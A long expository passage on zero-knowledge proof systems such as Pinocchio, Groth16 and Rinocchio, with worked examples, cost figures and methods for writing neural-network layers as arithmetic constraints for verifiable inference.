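Certain elliptic curves have pairings that are fast to compute. The result lies in the third group, where it cannot go through the pairing again, so a pairing allows one multiplication of hidden values and no more. A QAP identity is quadratic, so one is enough. If both inputs come from the same group, the test is

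e(g^(A(s)), g^(B(s))) = e(g^(C(s)), g) · e(g^(H(s)), g^(t(s))).

For the neuron at s = 5, the values of A, B, C, H and t are 17, 31, 143, 16 and 24. The exponent on the left is 17 · 31 = 527, and the exponent on the right is 143 + 16 · 24 = 527.

Gennaro and colleagues give this test as a simplified version of their scheme. On its own it is worthless, because the company could send the element g⁰ = 1 four times and the equation would become 1 = 1. The test shows that four hidden numbers satisfy the equation, but not that they came from the neuron's polynomials, from a single witness, or from the user's x and y.

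### How Pinocchio enforces a single witness

Pinocchio, the system of Parno and colleagues, adds four elements to the proof to close these gaps.

Three of them show that each sum uses the right polynomials. The setup draws a secret α and publishes, for every hidden variable j, g^(A_j(s)) and its α-copy, which is the same element raised to the power α. Someone who doesn't know α seems able to make a new pair related by α only by combining the published pairs, using the same coefficients on both sides. So the company sends its combination of the A_j and the α-copy of that combination, and the user checks with a pairing that e(copy, g) = e(original, g^α). The same method is used for B and C, each with its own secret. The published pairs cover only the hidden variables. The user adds the contribution of x and y, so the company cannot change it.

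The fourth extra element forces the company to use the same witness in all three sums. In the previous section, a company that used m₁ = 11 in A(x), 0 in B(x) and 3 in C(x) could pass the divisibility test with the false output 26. To prevent this, the setup draws another secret β and publishes only the bundle g^(β(A_j(s) + B_j(s) + C_j(s))) for each hidden variable. The company raises each bundle to the power of its witness value, which applies the same value to all three terms, and combines the results. The user then checks that the exponent of the combined result is β times the total of the three sums.

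This is still not enough when two polynomials are equal. In the neuron, m₁ has the same polynomial in A as in B, so using 4 in A and 2 in B gives the same total as using 3 in both. The third constraint would then be (4 + 2)(2 + 2) = 24, and the company could prove the false output 24. Pinocchio therefore multiplies the A polynomials by a secret factor r_A, the B polynomials by r_B and the C polynomials by r_A·r_B. The factors cancel in the divisibility test, but they stop the company from using different values of m₁ in A and B unnoticed.

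| Elements in the proof | Number | What the user checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden parts of A(s), B(s) and C(s) | 3 | Used in every check |
| Their α-copies | 3 | Each sum uses the right polynomials |
| Combination of the β-bundles | 1 | All three sums use the same witness |
| H(s) | 1 | A(s)B(s) − C(s) = H(s)t(s) |

### Zero knowledge by blinding

These eight elements do not reveal the weights directly, but they are the same every time the company uses the same witness. A user could guess the weights, compute the elements from the public key and compare them with the company's, which would take seconds for a neuron with small weights.

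The remedy is to add a random multiple of t(x) to each polynomial. With random numbers d_A, d_B and d_C, the company replaces A by A + d_A·t, B by B + d_B·t and C by C + d_C·t. The difference AB − C changes only by multiples of t, so t still divides it, and the new quotient is

H + d_A·B + d_B·A + d_A·d_B·t − d_C.

With d_A = 2, d_B = 1 and d_C = 3, the neuron's values at s = 5 become A = 65, B = 55, C = 215 and H = 140. The identity still holds, since 65 · 55 − 215 = 3,360 = 140 · 24. Because t(s) is not zero, choosing d_A, d_B and d_C at random makes the blinded values of A(s), B(s) and C(s) uniformly random. The checks then determine all the other elements, so the proof carries no information about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. Parno and colleagues found that blinding added 0.1% to the time to generate a proof.

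### Groth16: three elements and one equation

Groth's 2016 paper *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* reduced the proof to three elements by replacing all of Pinocchio's checks with one equation. The system, now known as Groth16, uses pairings with two different source groups, generated by g and h, because these asymmetric pairings are faster.

The setup draws five secrets: α, β, γ, δ and the point s. For every variable j it forms the bundle

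K_j = βA_j(s) + αB_j(s) + C_j(s).

The setup publishes g^(K_j/γ) for the public variables and g^(K_j/δ) for the hidden ones. It also publishes powers of s in both groups, the elements g^(sⁱt(s)/δ), and g or h raised to α, β, γ and δ as needed.

Leaving out the blinding, the prover sends g^a, h^b and g^c, where

- a = α + A(s)
- b = β + B(s)
- c = (sum of z_j·K_j over the hidden variables + H(s)t(s)) / δ

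To see why this works, multiply a by b:

(α + A(s))(β + B(s)) = αβ + βA(s) + αB(s) + A(s)B(s).

By the QAP identity, the last product equals C(s) + H(s)t(s). The right side is therefore αβ, plus the sum of z_j·K_j over all variables, plus H(s)t(s). The user knows the public z_j and computes that part of the sum, and c supplies the rest. In the exponents, ab = αβ + (public part/γ)·γ + cδ, which the user checks with pairings:

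e(g^a, h^b) = e(g^α, h^β) · e(g^(public part/γ), h^γ) · e(g^c, h^δ).

With s = 5, α = 2 and β = 3, the neuron gives a = 19 and b = 34, so the left exponent is ab = 646. The right exponent is the sum of αβ, a public part and cδ. Here αβ = 6, and the public part, computed from x = (3, 1) and y = 25, is 152. The hidden variables contribute 104 and H(s)t(s) contributes 384, so cδ = 488. The right exponent is therefore 6 + 152 + 488 = 646.

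The term αβ forces the prover to include α in a and β in b, so their product contains βA(s) and αB(s). The prover can match these terms only by using the bundles, which apply the same coefficient z_j to A_j, B_j and C_j. This replaces both the α-copies and the β check of Pinocchio.

The divisions by γ and δ keep the user's part of the equation separate from the prover's. If the company claims y = 26, the public part rises from 152 to 158. Without γ and δ, the company could subtract the published bundle for y, which equals 6 here, inside c and bring the total back to 646. With them, the bundle is published only after division by γ, and the equation multiplies c by δ, so subtracting the bundle inside c no longer cancels the increase.

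To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover picks random numbers r and u, adds rδ to a and uδ to b, and adjusts c to compensate. Both a and b are then uniformly random, and the equation determines c.

Pinocchio needs five equations and 11 pairings to check eight elements. Groth16 needs one equation and three pairings, since the user can compute e(g^α, h^β) once and store it. In a circuit with about as many variables as constraints, Groth16 also cuts the prover's exponentiations by about half, according to Groth's operation counts for symmetric pairings.

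### Could a proof be shorter still?

Groth also proved that a proof of this kind cannot consist of a single group element if the prover and verifier use only the ordinary group operations and an asymmetric pairing. To multiply two unknown parts of a proof, the verifier needs one element from each source group. If all the elements come from the same group, every check is linear in the proof. An attacker could then generate many true statements with their proofs, collect the linear equations, and use linear algebra to look for a proof that fits a new statement. This search would usually succeed if the statement is true and almost never if it is false. It would therefore give a fast way to tell true statements from false ones, even for problems where cryptographers believe that none exists.

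Groth left open whether two elements, one from each group, are enough. Writing every product as a difference of squares, 4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)², comes close. In a circuit made only of squarings, A(x) and B(x) are equal, so the prover has two field values to send instead of three. But this can double the number of gates, and with asymmetric pairings one of the values still has to appear in both groups.

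### Why the security proofs need knowledge assumptions

Pinocchio's argument assumed that anyone who produces a pair related by the secret α must have combined the published pairs, and so must know the coefficients. Cryptographers call this a knowledge assumption. Formally, the assumption is that for every efficient algorithm that outputs such pairs, there is an efficient extractor that outputs the coefficients.

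Most cryptographic assumptions are falsifiable, meaning that an efficient referee could recognise a successful attack. For example, one could refute the hardness of discrete logarithms by solving some random instances. Knowledge assumptions have no such test, because refuting one means showing that, for some algorithm, no extractor works. Such assumptions seemed unavoidable to Gennaro and colleagues because of a 2011 theorem by Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs, which shows that no standard (black-box) security proof can base a succinct non-interactive argument on falsifiable assumptions.

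Groth used this theorem to justify sending each value as a single element, without a copy that shows knowledge of it. This makes the proof smaller, but its security can't rest on the kind of assumption that Pinocchio uses. Groth16's security proof instead covers only attackers who treat the group as a black box, multiplying and pairing elements without exploiting how a computer represents them. It also excludes certain contrived cases. Other researchers had shown that, if strong forms of program obfuscation exist, an attacker given specially prepared extra data could make valid proofs from which nobody can extract a witness.

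### Who runs the setup

Anyone who keeps the setup secrets can prove false statements. In the neuron with y = 26, such a person could choose a = 19 and b = 34, solve 646 = 6 + 158 + cδ for c, and send a proof that passes. The zero-knowledge simulator uses the secrets in the same way to produce perfect-looking proofs without a witness. Whoever runs the setup must therefore destroy the secrets, and the user has to trust that they did.

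A user who runs the setup alone does not need to trust anyone else, but other people have no reason to accept the proofs. For public use, many participants generate the parameters jointly in a ceremony. In the group of 97 elements, suppose the first participant publishes 16, 221 and 142, which hide the powers of 5. The second picks 3, raises 221 to the power 3 and 142 to the power 9, and publishes the results, which hide the powers of 15. Each participant also proves that their update was consistent. The final s is the product of all the contributions and stays unknown as long as at least one participant destroys their share.

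Pinocchio and Groth16 also need a new setup for each circuit, because the keys contain that circuit's polynomials evaluated at s. If a neural network's weights are secret, they are part of the witness, so one setup works for every set of weights with the same architecture. The company can therefore retrain the model without a new setup, but adding a layer requires one. The processor-simulating circuit of Ben-Sasson and colleagues was an early way to avoid repeating the setup, since one set of keys covered every program up to a fixed size and running time, but proving simple arithmetic took far more computation.

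### What the proofs cost

On a 254-bit curve, an element of the first group takes 32 bytes and an element of the second takes 64. A Pinocchio proof has seven elements from the first group and one from the second, so it takes 288 bytes. A Groth16 proof has two from the first and one from the second, so it takes 128 bytes, or 192 on a common 381-bit curve. *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a verification time of less than a millisecond for a Groth16 proof. These figures do not depend on the size of the circuit, but the user also has to do one exponentiation for each public value. In a version of Pinocchio that Ben-Sasson and colleagues optimised, checking took 4.8 milliseconds plus half a microsecond per byte of public input, so a one-megabyte input would add half a second.

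The prover's work is much larger. For a circuit with a million gates, Ben-Sasson and colleagues measured 784 seconds with the original Pinocchio software and 147 seconds with their own, on a 2014 desktop computer. *ZK-Flex* (Putra, Duong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two operations take up about 95% of a Groth16 prover's time.

*Multi-scalar multiplication* (MSM) combines the published elements into the proof. It computes a product g₁^(k₁) · g₂^(k₂) · … with one factor per variable or constraint, where each exponent has about 256 bits. Computing every power separately takes roughly 384 group operations per factor. Provers instead use Nicholas Pippenger's method, which cuts each exponent into short pieces, for example 32 pieces of 8 bits. For each position, they sort the elements into 255 buckets by the value of the piece and multiply together the contents of each bucket. They then raise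 the bucket totals to the powers 1 to 255 and combine the positions. This takes little more than 32 operations per factor. *AutoLab* (2026), a set of engineering tasks for AI models, reports that its reference program for an H100 graphics processor (GPU) handles 262,144 factors in 59 milliseconds, against 532 milliseconds for the simple method. According to *ZKPU* (2026), operations in the second group require about four times as much computation as in the first, which is a reason to place only one of Groth16's three elements there.

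The prover computes H using the *number-theoretic transform* (NTT), which is the fast Fourier transform over a finite field. Standard versions need a length that is a power of two, so the prover pads the list of constraints. This padding can nearly double the length of the MSM for H. Putra and colleagues avoid most of it by allowing lengths with no prime factors other than 2, 3, 5 and 7. For 33 constraints, they pad to 35 instead of 64.

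The hardware and the circuit determine which of the two operations takes longer. MSM traditionally took about 70% of the proving time, so engineers worked on it first. Verma and colleagues compared the fastest public GPU programs with a server processor and found speed-ups of up to 800 times for MSM but only about 50 times for the NTT. With both on the GPU, the NTT took up to 91% of the proving time for large circuits. Putra and colleagues found a similar shift for matrix multiplication on a single processor core, where MSM took longer than the polynomial stage for small matrices but less time for large ones.

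Xia and colleagues measured both operations on an A100 GPU, and their results, published in November 2026, suggest that the two need different remedies. They found that arithmetic limits MSM, which used no more than 23% of the available memory bandwidth and spent much of its time waiting for earlier steps of long multiplications. Memory access limits the NTT, because it reads values that lie far apart. In *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU*, Carolino, Geren and colleagues (2026) ran PLONK, a related proof system, on two smaller GPUs. Proofs for 2^24 constraints, about 17 million, took just under 20 seconds on one and just under 30 on the other, and both ran out of memory at 2^25. An ordinary processor was faster at every size because of the time their program spent moving data to and from the GPU. The 800-fold speed-up for MSM was therefore achieved with carefully tuned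 code, and a straightforward port to a GPU may gain nothing.

Neural networks can exceed these sizes. Putra and colleagues list 865,000 constraints for LeNet, a small network for reading handwritten digits, 794 million for the image classifier AlexNet and 1.42 billion for its successor VGG16. Their proposed chip would complete the polynomial and curve stages for VGG16 in 7.6 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for an earlier GPU prover, but it has only been simulated. All three networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

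### Proof systems without a setup for each circuit

Marlin and PLONK, both from 2019, need only one setup for all circuits up to a maximum size, because their public parameters contain powers of s but nothing about any particular program. Anyone can later compute commitments to the polynomials that describe a circuit, and the prover opens these at random points together with its own. The proofs are larger and slower to check than Groth16's. In *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), replacing Groth16 with PLONK doubles the proof size and triples the verification time. Hash-based systems such as STARKs need no secret setup. They commit to data with Merkle trees instead of elliptic curves, which should also protect them against quantum computers, but their proofs are much longer and verification time grows with the size of the computation.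 Xia and colleagues compared the two kinds of commitment within another type of proof system, on one transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. With hashing, the proof grew from about 0.9 to 6.6 megabytes, while proving time fell by a third, to 9.3 seconds, and verification time fell from about 6 seconds to 2.4. Part of the speedup may come from the smaller field that the hash-based version used.

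## Variants for Boolean circuits and for rings: QSP and QRP

Gennaro and colleagues built the quadratic span program (QSP) for circuits of logic gates and introduced the QAP as a variant of it. The later quadratic ring program (QRP) uses the same identity as the QAP, but its values can be 64-bit machine integers or encrypted data, for which division often fails.

### Span programs

Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson proposed span programs in 1993 as a way to compute yes-or-no functions with linear algebra. A span program has a target vector and a list of other vectors, most of them labelled with a value of one input bit. For a given input, the available vectors are those whose labels match the input, plus any unlabelled, or free, vectors. The program accepts the input if some weighted sum of the available vectors equals the target.

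For example, this program accepts when two bits u₁ and u₂ are equal. Its target is (1, 1), and its vectors are:

- u₁ = 0: (1, 0)
- u₁ = 1: (0, 1)
- u₂ = 0: (0, 1)
- u₂ = 1: (1, 0)

The input (0, 0) makes the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) available, and their sum is the target, (1, 1). The input (0, 1) makes (1, 0) available twice, and no weighted sum of these equals the target.

Running a span program means solving a system of linear equations, which a computer with enough parallel processors can do in a number of steps that grows with the square of the logarithm of the system's size. Every function with a small span program therefore has a fast parallel algorithm. Most complexity theorists believe that some efficient computations have no such algorithm because each step depends on the previous one. If they are right, small span programs cannot express all efficient computations.

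### The gate checker and the wire checker

A span program can easily check a whole circuit if its input includes the value of every wire. It needs only a separate block of coordinates for each gate. Gennaro and colleagues call this a gate checker. But the inner wires are not part of the circuit's input, so their vectors must be free, and the prover can then use the vectors for both "wire = 0" and "wire = 1" at once.

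Suppose a wire c copies an input bit u, and the circuit outputs "c and not u". The output is always 0, so the program should never accept. Its gate checker is:

```
            copy gate    final gate
  target      1  1          1  1

  u = 0       1  0          1  0
  u = 1       0  1          0  0
  c = 0       0  1          0  0
  c = 1       1  0          0  0
  c = 1       0  0          0  1
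```

With u = 0, the first, third and fifth vectors add up to the target. The prover has set c to 0 for the copy gate and to 1 for the final gate. Gennaro and colleagues prove that a gate checker with free inner wires can fail only when a wire is given two values in this way.

Linear equations cannot express the missing rule, which is that the prover may use the vectors for 0 or the vectors for 1, but not both. A product can, because it is zero whenever at least one of its factors is. A QSP therefore has two lists of polynomials, v₀, …, v_m and w₀, …, w_m, and a target polynomial t(x). The polynomials take the place of the vectors, with their values at fixed points as the coordinates. The QSP accepts an input u if there are coefficients a_k and b_k, all zero for polynomials that do not belong to u, for which t(x) divides V(x)W(x), where

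- V(x) = v₀(x) + a₁v₁(x) + … + a_m v_m(x)
- W(x) = w₀(x) + b₁w₁(x) + … + b_m w_m(x)

Divisibility means that V or W is zero at every root of t. The construction uses three groups of roots. At the first group, W always equals 1, so V has to be zero, and the values of V there form a gate checker. At the second group the roles are reversed, which gives a second copy of the gate checker inside W. The third group forms the wire checker, where both factors vary. In the simplest case, a wire has one polynomial for each value and two roots, r₀ and r₁:

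```
                          at r₀   at r₁
  V uses "wire = 0"         0       1
  V uses "wire = 1"         1       0
  W uses "wire = 0"         1       0
  W uses "wire = 1"         0       1
```

If V and W use the same value, one of them is zero at each root. If V uses both values, it is non-zero at both roots, so W must be zero at both, which is possible only if W uses neither value. To rule this out, Gennaro and colleagues require the gate checkers to be "conscientious", meaning that every accepted combination uses at least one polynomial for every wire. An ordinary span program for "a or b" fails this requirement because it can reach its target using only a.

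The wire checker cannot replace the gate checker, because it would accept any consistent assignment of bits, including one that violates every gate.

### Shorter proofs, and why QAPs won

In 2010, Groth reduced a proof about a Boolean circuit to 42 group elements, but the public parameters and the prover's work both grew with the square of the circuit's size. The QSP proof has seven elements, and the parameters and the prover's work grow only quasi-linearly. Three elements hold the hidden values of V, W and the quotient H, three are their α-copies, and the last shows that V and W combine the right polynomials. The wire checker already prevents harmful inconsistencies between the coefficients of V and W, so a QSP proof, unlike a QAP proof, does not have to force them to be the same.

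However, the checkers make QSPs large. A circuit with s gates needs about 36s polynomials and a target polynomial of degree 130s. Helger Lipmaa simplified the construction by using ordinary span programs to check the gates and error-correcting codes to check that the wires are consistent.

Danezis, Fournet and colleagues (2014), in *Square Span Programs with Applications to Succinct NIZK Arguments*, found a simpler encoding. Any Boolean circuit can be built from NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. For bits a, b and c, the equation c = NAND(a, b) holds exactly when a + b + 2c − 2 is 0 or 1. Each wire's value must also be 0 or 1, so the whole circuit becomes a list of weighted sums that must each be 0 or 1. Doubling each sum and subtracting 1 turns these values into −1 and 1, the two numbers whose square is 1. If t(x) has one root for each sum, and V(x) equals the corresponding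 result at that root, the condition is that t(x) divides V(x)² − 1. This needs one list of polynomials, compared with two for a QSP and three for a QAP. The proof has four group elements, and Danezis and colleagues estimated that it would be 160 bytes long and take less than 6 milliseconds to check.

QAPs replaced QSPs for numerical work because they multiply whole numbers directly. A QAP needs one constraint to multiply two 32-bit integers, whereas a Boolean circuit first has to form all 32 · 32 = 1,024 products of single bits, which alone would add more than 130,000 to the degree of a QSP. Gennaro and colleagues found QAPs more efficient even for Boolean circuits, since a logic gate also takes only one constraint. With QAPs, their software took 8.9 seconds to prove the product of two 25 × 25 matrices of 32-bit numbers and 776 seconds for two 100 × 100 matrices.

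### Numbers that do not form a field

Ordinary processors compute in the ring of integers modulo 2^64. A QAP over a 254-bit field can imitate this, but each reduction modulo 2^64 requires splitting the number into bits, which takes about one constraint for each bit the number might have. *Rinocchio* (Ganesh, Nitulescu and Soria-Vazquez, 2021) notes that programmers use rules of thumb to decide where to place these reductions, because finding the best placement is too hard in practice.

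Encrypted data creates a similar problem. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. In the most efficient schemes, a ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, typically with between 2^10 and 2^15 coefficients each, and the server multiplies them modulo a fixed polynomial such as Y^N + 1. The coefficients are integers modulo q, where q is often a product of several primes to make the arithmetic faster. Such polynomials form a ring, and a circuit over a field generally needs many smaller operations to reproduce each ring operation.

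The QAP identity does not work over a ring without changes, because a polynomial with several roots there need not be divisible by the product of the corresponding linear factors. As the first section showed, X² − 1 has four roots modulo 8. Two of them are 1 and 3, but dividing X² − 1 by (X − 1)(X − 3) leaves the remainder 4X + 4. An honest prover whose constraints all hold might therefore find that no quotient H exists.

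The random-point test can fail whichever point is chosen. Modulo 8, 4X² + 4X is not the zero polynomial, but it equals zero at all eight points because X² + X is always even. The same is true of 2^63·(X² + X) modulo 2^64.

### Exceptional sets and ring extensions

Both failures occur because the difference between two points may have no inverse. An exceptional set is a set of ring elements in which the difference of any two distinct elements has an inverse. The usual proof about roots works within such a set S, because the difference between two roots can be cancelled as in a field. A non-zero polynomial of degree d therefore has at most d roots in S, and is non-zero at a random point of S with probability at least 1 − d/|S|.

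Modulo 2^64, only odd numbers have inverses. Among any three integers, two have the same parity, so their difference is even and has no inverse. An exceptional set therefore has at most two elements, such as 0 and 1, which is far too few for a circuit with a million constraints.

The remedy is to enlarge the ring with a new element Y, much as the complex numbers enlarge the real numbers with i. Modulo 8, let Y satisfy Y² + Y + 1 = 0. The elements of the larger ring have the form a + bY, and {0, 1, Y, Y + 1} is an exceptional set. For instance, Y − 1 has the inverse 5Y + 2, because

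(Y − 1)(5Y + 2) = 5Y² − 3Y − 2 = −8Y − 7 = 1 (mod 8).

In general, let Y be a root of a polynomial of degree D that has leading coefficient 1 and cannot be factored modulo 2. Adjoining Y to the integers modulo 2^64 gives a Galois ring, whose elements are lists of D integers modulo 2^64. Reduction modulo 2 turns the ring into a field with 2^D elements, and an element of the ring has an inverse exactly when its reduction is not zero. The 2^D lists that contain only zeros and ones form an exceptional set, because any two of them have different reductions and their difference therefore has an inverse. No exceptional set can be larger, since two of its elements would then have the same reduction.

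An identity with 2^20 constraints has degree just under 2^21, so limiting the chance of failure to 2^−128 requires an extension of degree 149. The program's values fit in the first of the 149 positions, but the polynomials that encode them use all 149.

### The QRP definition

A quadratic ring program over a ring R has the same parts as a QAP, but its polynomials have coefficients in R. It computes a circuit over R if a set of inputs and outputs is correct exactly when there are values in R for the remaining wires such that t(x) divides A(x)B(x) − C(x).

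To build a QRP from a circuit, Ganesh and colleagues assign each multiplication gate its own point from a single exceptional set. Interpolation then works because it divides only by differences between these points, which all have inverses. The proof that the constraints are equivalent to divisibility also still holds, since r₂ − r₁ can be cancelled.

When the program uses machine integers, the circuit must also ensure that each secret value in the witness is a machine integer and not some other element of the larger ring. For example, w² + w + 1 = 0 has no solution modulo 8, because the left side is always odd, but w = Y solves it in the larger ring. Decomposing each secret input into bits prevents this. The constraint b(b − 1) = 0 still allows only 0 and 1 in a Galois ring, because at least one of b and b − 1 has an inverse, so the other must be 0. The decomposition adds about 64 constraints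 for each 64-bit secret, including each secret weight.

### Rinocchio

Rinocchio, the proof system that Ganesh and colleagues built on QRPs, replaces Pinocchio's group exponents, which form a field, with encodings. An encoding E(a) is an encryption of a ring element a that lets anyone compute E(c₁a₁ + c₂a₂) from E(a₁) and E(a₂) without the key. As in Pinocchio, the setup draws a secret point s, here from the exceptional set, and publishes encodings of its powers and of the circuit's polynomials at s. The prover combines these into encodings of A(s), B(s), C(s) and H(s).

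These encodings have no public counterpart to Pinocchio's pairing, so the verifier has to decrypt the values with a secret key and then test the equations. Only the holder of the key can check a proof, and they could also forge one, so nobody else has reason to trust it. But if the prover has nothing to hide, the verifier can run the setup alone, which avoids a ceremony.

Another difficulty is that the prover may learn something about the secret key each time it finds out whether the verifier accepted a proof. Ganesh and colleagues prove security only against a prover that cannot query the verifier in this way. They suggest keeping the verifier's decisions secret or running a new setup after rejections.

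A Rinocchio proof has nine encodings, one more than the eight elements of a Pinocchio proof. The additional encoding is the α-copy of H(s), which Pinocchio can omit because its security proof uses a pairing to multiply hidden values.

The original proposal also suggested saving work by using an extension with barely more exceptional elements than the circuit has gates, and repeating the proof to reduce the chance of error. This would not be secure, because a prover who can choose any H of degree n can make a false identity hold at n + 1 points of the set at once. If s is drawn only from those points, a false proof passes every time, however often the proof is repeated. Repetition helps only if the set is considerably larger than the circuit.

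One of Rinocchio's two main applications is arithmetic modulo 2^64. For this, it uses an encryption scheme by Marc Joye and Benoît Libert that works on integers modulo a power of two, and it encrypts each of the D coefficients separately. Reductions modulo 2^64 are automatic in the ring, so they need no constraints, but comparisons still require decompositions into bits.

The other application is homomorphic encryption. A client sends encrypted data to a server, which returns an encrypted result and a proof that it performed the right computation. If q is a product of primes and p₁ is the smallest of them, the numbers from 1 to p₁ − 1 form an exceptional set, so the ciphertext ring may need no extension. Rinocchio avoids two restrictions of an earlier system by Fiore, Nitulescu and Pointcheval. That system required q to be a prime that matched a pairing group, and it made the server compute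 with polynomials whose degree grew with the depth of the circuit.

A server may also have private data, such as the weights of a machine-learning model. When the client decrypts the encrypted result, the random noise in it can reveal information about that data. Ganesh and colleagues propose that the server mask this noise by adding encryptions of zero.

zkFHE's *ringSNARK*, an open-source library, implements Rinocchio and a ring version of Groth16. For one type of ring, its encodings are orders of magnitude more efficient than those in the original design. Its developers describe it as research code that has not had a thorough security review and is unsuitable for production.

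### Dinocchio and encrypted matrix products

*Dinocchio* (Sotiraki, Wang and Zhang, 2026) divides Rinocchio's work among many machines. It cuts the circuit into m parts and assigns each to a separate sub-prover. To keep the final proof from growing with m, a master prover combines the results. It multiplies the identity for each part by a different power of x, spaced so that errors in different parts cannot cancel, and adds the identities. The master prover then treats the sub-provers' encodings as ring elements and uses a second layer of Rinocchio to prove that it combined them correctly. The final proof has 11 encodings, however many machines take part.

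Their test case is the product of two encrypted 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes more than 2^32 constraints, or about four billion. By their formulas, the multiplications account for only about 2^26. Each ciphertext packs 4,096 numbers, and nearly all the remaining constraints check that the server rearranged those numbers correctly.

Sotiraki and colleagues estimate that 128 sub-provers would take 9.23 hours to produce a proof. The proof would be 11.4 megabytes and take less than 16 seconds to check. They calculated the proving time from measurements of individual operations on a cloud server with 16 virtual processors, not from a complete run. The one-time setup could take up to 228 hours for circuits of this size.

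For a second matrix with twice as many columns, they estimate 16 hours, compared with more than 1,740 hours for Rinocchio on its own. This cuts the waiting time by a factor of 108 but does not reduce the total work, since 128 sub-provers working for 16 hours use about 2,050 machine-hours. They also tested a competing method, based on sum-check, on one encrypted matrix-vector product. Repeating it for all 8,192 columns would take about 48 hours with 16 cores. If each sub-prover is a machine of similar size, the competing method needs about one-fortieth of the computation, but its proofs would exceed two gigabytes and take more than an hour to check.

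The estimates also appear to assume a weak soundness guarantee. The ciphertext modulus is about 2^54, which limits the exceptional set to roughly that many elements. For 2^32 constraints, this bounds the probability that a false identity passes at only about 2^−21, or one in two million. A cheating prover cannot test its attempts in private, because only the verifier can check them. Even so, reaching 2^−128 would require repeated proofs or a larger ring, either of which would increase the proving time. Sotiraki and colleagues do not claim that their system resists quantum attacks, as lattice-based encryption often does, because other researchers have shown that the assumption behind the system's encodings fails against a quantum attacker.

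### What QRPs offer machine learning

QRPs currently offer little to a company that wants to prove the output of a secret model to many users. Each user would need a secret key and a separate setup, and could not show the proof to an auditor. Avoiding reductions modulo 2^64 also saves little for neural networks that use small integers. A sum of 4,096 products of 8-bit numbers fits in 28 bits, so it needs no reduction in a 254-bit field. Activation functions such as ReLU need comparisons, which still require splitting values into bits in a ring.

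QRPs are a better match for inference on encrypted prompts, where the user already holds a decryption key and is the only person who needs to check the answer. A proof that only one verifier can check is less of a drawback in that setting. But the estimate of nine hours on 128 machines covers a single matrix product, and a language model computes many for each response. Developers who want to prove native machine arithmetic also do not have to use a QRP, because sum-check can work directly over rings. *ZKP over Rings* adapts sum-check to integers modulo powers of a prime, including powers of two, using the same Galois rings.

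## Writing a neural network as constraints

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is long sums of products, which R1CS expresses directly. The activation functions and other non-linear steps between these sums need comparisons or exponentials and take far more constraints per value. A compiler has to turn the model's floating-point numbers into field elements before it can write either kind of step as constraints.

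### Fixed-point numbers in a field

Quantisation multiplies each real number by a scale factor 2^s and rounds the result to an integer. A negative integer −a becomes p − a, where p is the modulus, so the upper part of the field holds the negative numbers. *Bionetta* (2025), which presents a framework for generating proofs on phones, gives an example with s = 5 and p = 9,967. The number 0.2 becomes 6, because 32 · 0.2 = 6.4, and −0.3 becomes −10, or 9,957 in the field. Their product is 6 · 9,957 ≡ 9,907 (mod 9,967), which represents −60. Both numbers were scaled by 32, so their product is scaled by 1,024 and stands for −60/1,024, or about −0.059, compared with the exact answer of −0.06.

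Every multiplication adds another s bits after the binary point, so the values in a deep network soon become too large for the field. An early tool, keras2circom, did not solve this problem. According to *Bionetta*, the scale factor in keras2circom cannot exceed about 10^(76/ℓ) for a network with ℓ layers, which is only about 340 for 30 layers.

Other systems divide by the scale factor after a multiplication, using the integer division with remainder described earlier. Negative products need an extra step. In *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025), the prover first adds a constant so that the number it divides is never negative. If all honest products lie between −256 and 255, the prover handles the earlier product −60 by adding 256 and dividing by 32, which gives 196 = 32 · 6 + 4. Subtracting 256/32 = 8 from the quotient leaves −2, which stands for −2/32 = −0.0625. Range checks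 force the remainder to lie below 32 and the quotient 6 to lie below 16, so a dishonest prover cannot use a different quotient and remainder. The developer has to choose these limits carefully, because if an unusual input pushes a value outside them, even an honest company cannot produce a proof.

Rounding need not make a model less accurate. In *ZKML*, Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024) found that quantisation changed the accuracy of three image classifiers by at most 0.01 percentage points. Individual outputs can still differ from those of the floating-point model.

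### A dense layer

A dense layer computes a weighted sum of all its inputs for each of its outputs. Suppose the first layer of a digit recogniser has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and 128 outputs. If the weights are secret, each of the 784 · 128 = 100,352 products multiplies two variables and takes one constraint, while the additions take none. This count excludes any checks that the weights are small and match the published commitment.

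If the weights are public constants of the circuit, the products take no constraints. *Bionetta* relies on this. Its intended users prove things about a secret photograph, for example that a face matches an earlier picture, with a public model. The method does not suit a company with a secret model. It also ties a Groth16 setup to one set of weights, so every retraining requires a new setup.

### ReLU

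The activation function ReLU returns a value v unchanged if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. For a signed k-bit value, the prover decomposes v + 2^(k−1) into k bits. The top bit is 1 exactly when v is not negative, and multiplying v by this bit gives the output. For example, with k = 8 and v = 60, the sum is 188, or 10111100 in binary, so the output is 60. With v = −60, the sum is 68, or 01000100, so the output is 0.

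Decomposing a k-bit value takes k + 1 constraints and the multiplication takes one more, so a 32-bit value needs 34. The 128 outputs of the dense layer need 4,352 constraints, which is about 4% of the total when the weights are secret and the entire total when they are public. *Bionetta* decomposes values to the full width of a 254-bit field and counts 255 constraints for each ReLU. At that rate, a layer with 32 × 32 × 32 outputs needs 8.36 million constraints.

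The same bits can give the rescaled value. After the sign bit, the bits of 60 are 0111100, and dropping the last five leaves 01, which is 60/32 rounded down. This avoids a separate division wherever a ReLU follows a sum of products.

Squaring, the activation in the earlier two-input neuron, takes only one constraint, but it doubles the number of bits after the binary point, and the rescaling then needs a decomposition anyway. *Bionetta* rejects polynomial activations for this reason. Instead, it reduces the number of ReLUs by inserting a narrow layer between two wide ones and applying ReLU only there. This loses some accuracy, but *Bionetta* describes this loss as insignificant in a well-chosen architecture.

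### Maxima, divisions and exponentials

Max-pooling shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. For a 2 × 2 window, the prover has to find the larger of two values three times. Each time requires one comparison and one choice, which together take 35 constraints for 32-bit values, so the window takes 105 constraints. Average-pooling needs only a sum and a division by a constant.

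Dividing one 32-bit variable by another takes 100 constraints, nearly all of them for range checks.

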